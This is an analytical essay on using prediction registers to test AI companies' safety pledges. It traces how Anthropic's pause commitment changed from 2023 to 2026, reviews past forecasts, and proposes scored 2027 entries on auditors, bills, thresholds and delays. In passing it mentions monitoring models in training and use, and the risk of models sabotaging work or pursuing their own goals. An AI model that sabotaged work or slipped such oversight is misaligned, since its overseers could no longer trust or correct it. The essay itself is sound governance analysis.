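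American law still allows some trading on private information. The CFTC is concerned with the breach of a duty, so on the reading in Croke Fairchild's *Beware the “Duty Free Zone”* (2026), someone who learns something from a company but has no duty to keep it confidential may be able to bet on it lawfully.

### Whether insider trading helps

Supporters of insider trading argue that it makes prices more accurate. An employee who knows that a release will be delayed can move the price toward the truth, which helps everyone who reads the price. Kalshi and Polymarket once courted insiders as a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The idea appeals to people trying to understand secretive AI companies because staff know far more than any outside forecaster.

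The benefit is smaller for questions about motive. Insiders can profit only if the event becomes public, because otherwise the judges won't learn they were right. If managers overrule the safety staff and nobody leaks it, a bet that this would happen loses. Insider trading therefore mostly reveals early what would have come out anyway. Insiders also have a reason to hide what they know while they are still buying, as they did on Manifold. Le's results also give the theory little support. If large traders are better informed, their trades should bring prices closer to the truth, but on Kalshi's political markets large trades were associated with prices even further from it. Polymarket's data didn't clearly show the same pattern.

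The more serious objection is that some insiders control the outcome. Suppose a manager must publish a safety report before a model goes on sale, and a contract that pays $1 if the report is late costs 20 cents. The manager could buy 50,000 contracts for $10,000, hold the report back by a day and collect $50,000. The market would have caused the failure the register was supposed to measure, and critics would count it as evidence against the company. A company could also make an embarrassing event look unlikely by betting against it in a thinly traded market.

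For this purpose, a ban on trading by people who can influence the outcome is worth the lost information. Employees who know their company is breaking its promises can still tell a journalist or a regulator, which gives the public the facts and moves the price. The register's owner should also save the market price when the list of predictions closes, so that critics and defenders aren't compared with a later price that reflects inside knowledge they didn't have.

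## Predictions about Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise. Between those dates, forecasters, traders and a few commentators recorded predictions about what would happen to it. Others said only afterwards that they had expected the change. The case shows how recorded predictions can add to an argument about a company, though these ones left some things out.

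### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next AI Safety Level in time. It would test a model every three months and each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It intended the tests to give a warning while a model still had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach the danger threshold, so that no model could pass the threshold between tests.

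If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too sensitive, Anthropic could resume, but only after updating the policy with new tests. If the model was close to the danger threshold, training would not resume until the measures were in place. If it had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

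Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did, an excuse that later became central.

Two clauses allowed changes to the policy. The board of directors could revise it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, and Anthropic expected most revisions to be "incremental". Anthropic could also substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, which would have to be far more serious than ordinary commercial competition. Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, and where AI could help with the defence.

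In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement it wrote for the British government at the time, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that the second version contained a much wider exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, though it would then have to press the US government for regulation. The exception now covered any careless competitor, where previously the other developer had to be a rogue state. The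 promise was therefore conditional from October 2024, but the condition was in a footnote and many people went on treating the promise as firm.

Anthropic made two smaller retreats in May 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for that level's warning signs, before it trained any model at the third. Opus 4 came out with third-level protections, and Obsolete reported that the policy then in force had capability thresholds for the fourth level but no such tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". About a week before the release, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic had also amended a footnote so that third-level security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

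### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

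| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause or delay | Pause or delay | No general promise to pause |
| How rivals' conduct matters | Exception only in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |

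Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors did less. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do more or if it is clearly ahead. Existing protections stay in place. The main loss is in future protections, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing its model weights, which is now only a recommendation for the industry.

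In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps this structure.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for a single company to build. RAND, for example,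 considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, said its main purpose was to correct flaws in the policy's design. He did not regard the political climate as news. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting them could force a slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. He expected that meeting the higher security standards in time would have meant pausing, possibly for years, while competitors continued.

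Karnofsky also said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One critic replied that Karnofsky stood to make a fortune when Anthropic sold its shares. That is a reason to look for other evidence of the pressure he described, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

### Forecasts of a pause

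Eleven days after the first policy took effect, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because the company had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the question resolved to No for all three companies.

Anyone who forecast No was right, but the result is nearly useless as evidence about Anthropic. The company first applied its third-level protections in May 2025, after the question had closed. Until then it had reported no test result that would have required a pause, so it would have carried on whether or not it intended to follow the policy.

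Another question, which covered the period that mattered, came out of an online argument in October 2023 over whether the policy contained any real conditions for stopping. One participant thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force a pause, but did not know whether Anthropic would announce it. Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum for people worried about AI, then opened a Manifold market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, on whether those requirements would delay the company's work on stronger models by a month or more. The market's probability was 35% at an early point and 21% later, with 29 traders.

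Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, was to judge the result with Evan Hubinger, who works there. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in a fixed order until one agreed to decide. The third was Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and rewrote the policy the market was about. He would have been asked only if the first two had declined, but a register that runs for several years needs a rule for replacing judges who go to work for one of the parties.

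Habryka's rules handled revisions better. A trader asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped its current commitments. Habryka answered that a pause under new commitments would count if the new ones were more or less strictly stronger than the old ones. If the commitments changed in any other way, he would resolve the market to No, because the 2023 commitments would then not have mattered. Under that rule, version 3.0 points to No. That resolution would give the 21% forecast a Brier score of 0.21², or 0.044, which is good for a single question.

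But a company can produce a No either by having the security ready on time, which was the aim of the policy, or by weakening the requirement until it is easy to meet. In May 2025 Anthropic did some of both when it put real security measures in place and excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. A Yes would have been ambiguous too. One trader thought Anthropic might well pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and resume, but put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at about 5%.

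Habryka could have removed much of the ambiguity by splitting the market into two questions: whether Anthropic would weaken the security requirements before they applied to a model, and whether the requirements would cause a pause if Anthropic left them unchanged.

### Hermle and Leicht's prediction

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht came closest to predicting what happened. They wrote in July 2024, as Gallagher reports, that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that an AI company needs enormous sums from investors and computing suppliers, and that these backers will not fund models the company may decide not to release. Nobody outside the company can force it to keep its policy. They also pointed out that Meta had published no such policy at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it.

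At the time, a reader who worked for a group promoting self-regulation by AI companies thought the prediction was far too strong. The reader argued that companies in other industries often keep expensive voluntary promises, such as cutting their carbon emissions, and that a company looks hypocritical to its staff and customers if it abandons a promise. The reader also thought the leaders of AI companies were unusually worried about the technology, so profit was a poor guide to what they would do.

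Both sides can claim some support from the record. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment before the higher levels applied, when the promise was about to become inconvenient. But it had kept the third-level commitments, which took work from many of its teams and are still in force. Hermle and Leicht gave no deadline or probability, and did not say whether a company that rewrites half of a policy "discards" it. If they had registered "Anthropic will withdraw its general promise to pause before the end of 2026", the prediction would clearly have come true.

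Optimists were no more precise. Paul Christiano, whose work Anthropic drew on for its policy, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* in October 2023 that responsible scaling policies made a pause more likely if companies could not put protections in place quickly enough. He also thought voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Later events don't refute him, because the policy might have raised the chance of a pause from 2% to 10%, for example, without producing one.

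### Yudkowsky's unrecorded prediction

After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in it. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty, and to stop being surprised in the same direction each time. He added that they should judge his cynicism only by how things ended up, not by promises a company had yet to keep.

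One reader asked where he had said this in advance. The reader had searched with an AI research tool and found criticism of Anthropic's public relations and of safety tests in general, but no statement that this policy was empty. The reader said the general criticism did not count, because a policy can be inadequate without being empty, and offered to withdraw the complaint if anyone could supply a link.

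Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made several such predictions at a conference in 2024, in a long conversation that included Anthropic staff. More than thirty people had been in the room, and the participant thought that saying something loudly in front of that many people was about as close to a public record as one usually gets.

The reader replied that people may say what they used to believe, and others should politely accept it, but someone who claims to be a good forecaster is asking for trust and so needs better evidence. People who had been in the room should take the prediction into account, and the reader would too if several of them described it. But ten witnesses to a conversation two years earlier would probably remember ten slightly different versions, and none could reliably report Yudkowsky's exact words, how confident he was, or what else he predicted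 that day. By the end of the exchange, the two had nearly agreed.

The reader was right about the standard. Yudkowsky probably did make the prediction, since a witness came forward and it fits everything else he has written about AI companies. But outsiders can't reconstruct the full list of his predictions. His scoring rule makes this worse, because he counts broken promises in his favour but never counts promises kept so far against him. He has a fair point that an untested promise is not a kept one, but setting a deadline for each prediction would have dealt with that.

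Even with a recording, this one success couldn't distinguish good judgement from habitual pessimism, because someone who expects every company to break every promise would also have called the policy empty. A forecaster shows judgement by also naming promises that a company will keep. The reader searched and found one remark of that type, in which Yudkowsky doubted that Anthropic would do even moderately bad things to vulnerable users.

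Critics who accused Anthropic of breaking its word also relied partly on statements that nobody had written down. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Outsiders should give an unwritten promise no more weight than an unwritten prediction. But the critics have the stronger case, because they can also cite Anthropic's published policy and its statement to the British government.

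Williams and Freund, who view the new policy fairly favourably, wrote that losing the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They may well have thought so, but readers have no more evidence of that earlier belief than of Yudkowsky's prediction.

### Evidence about promises and evidence about motives

The change is strong evidence that promises like this do not bind a company. Suppose a binding promise has a 5% chance of being withdrawn within two and a half years, and one that gives way under pressure has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 12, so someone who began at even odds should now be 92% confident that the promise was of the weaker type. These numbers are illustrative and were chosen after the event, but a critic or a defender would need very different ones to avoid this conclusion. Four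 of the leading companies have weakened similar pledges, which is further evidence for it.

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic ruled out its rivals' behaviour as an excuse and limited the exception to something close to a war. Defenders can object that the policy always allowed for revision, so Anthropic never claimed to be bound in all circumstances. That is true of the text from October 2024 onwards, but it is a poor reading of the 2023 version.

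The same event is much weaker evidence about motive, because safety-washing, racing and constraint all made it likely. If these explanations began with equal probability and gave the event a 60%, 70% and 50% chance respectively, their probabilities afterward would be 33%, 39% and 28%. Capture is barely relevant because it concerns public rules. Hermle and Leicht's argument even implies that motive makes no difference, because they expected investors to force the most safety-minded company to behave like the others. Their correct prediction is therefore no evidence that Anthropic was insincere.

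How Anthropic made the change is a little more informative. Williams and Freund list its options as keeping the promise and pausing when necessary, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it and explaining why. A company that wanted the promise only for its image would probably have kept it until it required a sacrifice, then quietly used the exception. Anthropic announced the change and accepted the bad press, which is some evidence against safety-washing.

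Critics can answer that the commitment would soon have become a burden to Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its next threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own.

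This looks as if Anthropic weakened its commitment just before it would have had to act on it. It also fits Karnofsky's account that the old thresholds put pressure on the company to deny what its models could do. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

### Predictions that would have separated the explanations

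If Anthropic was sincere but constrained, it should have given up only the commitments it could not reasonably keep unless competitors did the same. Williams and Freund suggested two commitments that it could have added without much difficulty. One was a minimum budget or number of staff for the goals in its roadmap, and the other was board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. On the day version 3.0 came out, forecasters could have registered the prediction that Anthropic would adopt at least one of these by the end of 2026. A defender might have given this prediction a 50% chance if Anthropic was constrained and 15% if it was safety-washing or racing.

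Neither commitment appears in Anthropic's notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3. In April, however, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A defender would call this a real transfer of power that no competitor had forced on the company, while a critic would say that a review delays nothing and burdens the company little. The critic would be ahead under the prediction's wording, so defenders have reason to insist on naming, before the list closes, the steps they would count.

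The roadmap offers another test. Five weeks after publishing it, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Critics can fairly say that launching a project is an easy goal, and defenders can reply that Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Both sides would learn more from letting a critic choose the hardest goal on the list and predicting whether Anthropic will meet it than from counting the goals it has met.

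Anthropic's lobbying should also differ depending on which explanation is right. Williams and Freund argue that if nobody can act alone, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for rules that bind everyone. One critic went further and said that a company forced to abandon a safeguard should tell the public so as loudly as it could. A defender answered that Anthropic was doing this by publishing the risks of its own models and the measures the whole industry would need. In February, the critic and the defender could each have registered a prediction about the next federal bill Anthropic supported, such as whether the bill would let a regulator block a dangerous release without first going to court.

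The most direct test is what Anthropic does when competition no longer constrains it, and the new policy appears to provide for that case. An appendix commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one like it. But this condition favors Anthropic, which would have to be nearly certain about its rivals' secret plans before it had to wait. A racing company could therefore keep the promise for years without delaying anything.

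The appendix also covers the case in which all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards. One competitor without strong safeguards is enough to cancel that commitment. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of showing that its safeguards were strong, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

A useful prediction would have independent judges, rather than Anthropic, decide whether the company had a lead. Critics and defenders could agree on a measure, such as being six months ahead on a set of outside tests, and predict whether Anthropic would delay its next model if the judges found that it had such a lead. A critic might say 5%, expecting Anthropic to point to a rival close enough to justify continuing, and a defender might say 60%. When version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance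 of its models crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so the prediction might have been tested fairly soon.

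## An example register of predictions for 2027

The five predictions below apply to each of the six companies that signed an AI safety accord with President Trump in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The wording is the same for every company, so the register contains 30 predictions. The list closes on 15 December 2026, before the first deadline, and the judges follow the same rules as for the finished entry about OpenAI.

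| Entry | What the company will do | Deadline | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publicly name the outside auditor it has hired under the accord | 31 December 2026 | Saying that it has hired an auditor without saying whom |
| 2 | Publish that auditor's findings, including at least one adverse one, with the auditor's confirmation that nothing important is missing | 31 December 2027 | The company's own summary of the audit |
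| 3 | Urge Congress in writing to pass a named bill that lets a federal agency block a model before release | 31 December 2027 | Support for an unintroduced draft, or for a bill that makes the agency win in court first |
| 4 | Loosen a safety threshold within 90 days before releasing a model that the old threshold would have stopped | Release by 31 December 2027 | A change that made no difference to whether the company could release the model |
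| 5 | Delay a flagship model by 30 days or more because it failed a safety test, while a rival's comparable model is on sale | Thirtieth day of delay by 31 December 2027 | A delay the government asked for, or one over a fault that ordinary customers would notice |

### The White House accord and its auditors

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Under the accord, a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole system. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

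It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
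| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The White House statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to "hire an external auditor" but not to name it. Entry 1 requires a name because outsiders can't check the hiring without one. A company could keep its promise to the White House and still make the prediction false. Anthropic may easily meet this requirement, since Amodei wrote in November that it had already begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. Naming one of them as its auditor under the accord would satisfy the entry.

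Entry 2 is much harder to satisfy. Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, so the company would choose whether to publish their findings. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a careful company could reach the end of 2027 with nothing to publish yet.

Because the company picks the auditor, a clean report does not count. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, raised a similar problem with Anthropic's leaked bill, under which evaluators could certify themselves. He expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The rule is unfair to a company whose first audit is honest and finds nothing wrong, but that should be rare.

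Some critics think voluntary audits are not enough even if the companies publish them. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted mandatory, independent audits and government safety standards. They could still use entry 2, since a year in which no company publishes an adverse finding would support their case for a law.

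### Bills that would let the government block a model

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on the most capable AI models are before Congress or in draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The last row of the table covers the draft that Anthropic circulated, as Stanciuc describes it.

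| Bill | Who would test the models | How the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models, but the bill has no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
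| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the companies could pay | The department would have to persuade a federal court of an imminent risk |

None of the first three would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them, including laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though the company has promised to rewrite that part. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest, but most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

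Entry 3 excludes drafts that have not been introduced because Anthropic's draft bill would otherwise have satisfied it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The draft would let the government block a model, but only through a court. The entry also excludes bills with that limit, because a company that wants to capture its regulator might support a weak bill to keep out a strong one. Hashim warned that Anthropic's bill could keep out a stronger one, whatever the company intended.

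The companies start from different positions on this entry. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, says that the government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the end of November Amodei also wanted the government to be able to stop a training run inside a company, through a defined administrative process. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on capability, but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

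A company can also support a bill without risking much if it expects the bill to fail. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Parekh notes that any bill would still need the President's signature. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, perhaps with different terms. The judges will need to read the version that the company endorsed.

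### Thresholds and delays

Under entry 4, the old threshold "would have stopped" a model if the framework in force on 15 December 2026 forbade its release or required safeguards the company did not have. The judges need either a published test result or a statement from the company that it could not rule out the model having crossed the threshold. Raising the threshold, deleting it and adding an exception all count as loosening.

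Anthropic's removal of its threshold for AI research in February 2026 would probably not have counted under entry 4, because crossing that threshold would not have obliged the company to hold the model back. Critics who think this makes the entry too narrow could register a broader one about any loosening, but companies loosen thresholds for many reasons, and entry 4 is informative about motive because of the timing it specifies. A company that has read the register could still evade the entry by loosening the threshold 91 days before the release.

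Entry 5 counts a failure only if it involves a danger for which the company's safety framework sets a threshold, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This excludes most ordinary quality control. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably would not have counted either, because customers would have noticed that model's faults.

Several recent slowdowns would also fall outside the entry. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve the next one. These steps may make its models safer, but they were not a response to a finished model failing a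 test. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced them, so investors did not seem to mind. A company that holds back a finished model while customers can buy a rival's gives up sales, so that delay is a costlier signal.

The judges will also need to know who wanted the delay. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in August but did not publish it. So outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company chose a delay itself or the government requested it. A delay counts only if the company gives the failed test as the reason, or if two outlets named in the register each report that reason, citing people with direct knowledge.

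### Probabilities under the four explanations

The probabilities in this table are illustrative. They are for one unnamed company that develops and sells its own models, and each column shows the probabilities if the explanation at the top is the company's main motive.

| Entry | Capture | Safety-washing | Racing | Sincere but constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names its auditor | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
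| 2. Publishes adverse findings | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3. Backs a bill with power to block | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 4. Loosens a threshold before a release | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 5. Delays a flagship model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A real register would use the same wording for every company but different figures. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so delaying a model would cost it less than a similar delay would cost OpenAI. Anthropic is more likely than the others to satisfy entry 3 under every explanation, because Amodei has already publicly asked for more than the entry requires. If the chance for Anthropic is 80% under constraint and 75% under safety-washing, its support would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07.

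Entry 3 is also hard to interpret under the capture hypothesis. Karpf observed that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race, and a leader can gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act might also burden small developers more than large ones. Someone who shares David Sacks's view of Anthropic would therefore raise the 0.30, while someone who shares Brian Merchant's would lower it.

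### Why a delay is more informative than an auditor's name

Naming an auditor takes little effort and is easy to see, and all six companies have promised the White House that they will hire one. A company with any of the four motives would probably name one. If all four explanations start at 25%, a named auditor raises the probability of "sincere but constrained" only to 0.90/3.40, or 26.5%.

A missing name would be somewhat more informative, lowering that explanation to 0.10/0.60, or about 17%, and raising racing to 33%. This is a hoop test, but a weak one, because the companies had only four weeks between agreeing on the date and reaching it. A missing name might mean that the lawyers were still working on the contract.

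The probabilities for entry 5 vary much more because a company has to lose something to make the prediction come true. Its customers can buy the rival's model during the delay, and the public would hardly have noticed the danger if the company had released the model on time. A racing company has little reason to accept that loss. A safety-washing company might accept it for the publicity, but it could get publicity and lose less by naming an auditor. With equal priors, a delay would raise the probability of "sincere but constrained" from 25% to 62.5% and lower the probability of "racing" to about 6%.

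The length of the delay also matters. Readers would learn little from an entry about a year's delay, because even a sincere company could rarely wait that long. A thirty-day delay is long enough to lose a company some sales, but it would not put the company six months behind its rivals.

The 20% chance for a sincere company is low because four things have to happen in the same year: a model fails a serious test, the company needs at least a month to fix it, a rival has a comparable model on sale, and the public learns the reason. If there is no delay, the probability of "sincere but constrained" falls only from 25% to about 22%. The judges should record whether any failed test became public, since a company whose models all passed had no reason to delay.

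### Multiplying the likelihoods

Suppose a company names its auditor in December. The auditor later finds that the company's new flagship model gives useful help with biological weapons. The company delays the model for six weeks and publishes the auditor's report. It does not loosen any thresholds or support any of the bills. Entries 1, 2 and 5 have come true, and entries 3 and 4 have not.

For an entry that did not come true, the likelihood is one minus the probability in the table. If the results are independent under each explanation, the forecaster multiplies the five likelihoods:

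- Capture: 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00268
- Safety-washing: 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.00102
- Racing: 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.00095
- Sincere but constrained: 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.02295

The products are small because any exact combination of five results is improbable, but only the products' relative sizes matter. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives "sincere but constrained" a probability of 83%, which is its product (0.02295) divided by the sum of all four products.

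This combination is rare. The most likely combination, with a probability of about 37% if the priors are equal, is that the company names its auditor and none of the other four predictions comes true. In that case, the probability of "sincere but constrained" falls from 25% to 15%, while capture rises to 31%, racing rises to 29% and safety-washing stays at 25%. An uneventful year would therefore count modestly against the company but would hardly help distinguish between the three less flattering explanations.

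### Two entries about one event

The 83% is too high because the calculation treated the delay and the adverse report as independent evidence, when both followed from one failed test in the audit. Once the company had announced why it was holding the model back, it had much less to lose by publishing the auditor's findings.

The simplest correction is to count entries 2 and 5 as one result. Leaving out the likelihoods for entry 2 gives products of 0.0268 for capture, 0.0204 for safety-washing, 0.0095 for racing and 0.0765 for "sincere but constrained". The probability of "sincere but constrained" then falls from 83% to 57%.

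That correction may go too far, because a company that announces a delay could still hide the details. Forecasters who anticipate this can register the conditional probability that a company will publish the adverse findings given that it has delayed the model. Suppose this is 60% for a sincere company and 40% for a company with any other motive. Multiplying by these figures instead of those for entry 2 gives "sincere but constrained" a probability of 67%.

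Entries 4 and 5 depend on each other in the opposite way. Once a company has removed the threshold a model would have failed, it has no failed test to delay for. If entry 4 comes true, the absence of a delay should not count as additional evidence against the company.

The same entry can also depend on an event that affects all six companies. If the White House moves the deadline for hiring auditors to March, six predictions could fail together for a reason unrelated to any company's motives.

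### A sceptic's priors

Equal priors are a convenience, and few people in this dispute hold them. Suppose a sceptic starts with 40% on racing, 30% on safety-washing, 20% on capture and only 10% on "sincere but constrained". The sceptic accepts the likelihoods in the table, so only the priors change. The final probabilities for the same results are:

| Explanation | Equal priors, five separate results | Equal priors, entries 2 and 5 as one | Sceptic's priors, five separate results | Sceptic's priors, entries 2 and 5 as one |
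|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 10% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Safety-washing | 4% | 15% | 9% | 27% |
| Racing | 3% | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| Sincere but constrained | 83% | 57% | 65% | 33% |

The sceptic's confidence that the company is sincere rises from 10% to 33% in the last column. That is a large change, but the sceptic still thinks some other motive is twice as likely. A critic could therefore take the results into account and still doubt that the company is sincere.

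In this example, how forecasters treat dependent results matters slightly more than which priors they choose. A sceptic who counts the results separately ends up more confident in the company than a neutral reader who combines them. Forecasters should therefore register which entries they will combine, and under what circumstances, before the list closes. Otherwise, once they had seen which choice helped their case, a defender could count the delay and the report separately and a critic could insist on combining them.

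### How many results it would take to agree

Suppose a defender is 80% confident that a company is sincere but constrained, and a critic is 20% confident. To keep the arithmetic simple, both think that the only alternative is safety-washing. Their odds on sincerity are 4 and 1/4. If they accept results with a combined likelihood ratio of L in favour of sincerity, the gap between them becomes

4L/(1 + 4L) − L/(L + 4).

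The gap falls to ten percentage points when L is about 33. A delay like the one in entry 5 has a ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4, so three independent delays are enough:

| Delays so far | Defender | Critic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 1 | 94% | 50% | 44 |
| 2 | 98% | 80% | 18 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 94% | 5 |

Other results would bring them together faster or much more slowly. The number in the last column is calculated by assuming that the same result occurs repeatedly and independently.

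| Result | Likelihood ratio, sincerity to safety-washing | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes adverse findings | 6.0 | 2 |
| It delays a flagship model | 4.0 | 3 |
| It backs a bill with power to block | 1.25 | 16 |
| It names its auditor | 1.06 | 62 |
| It does not delay a flagship model all year | 0.84 | 21 |

In the last row the two people would come to agree that the company is safety-washing.

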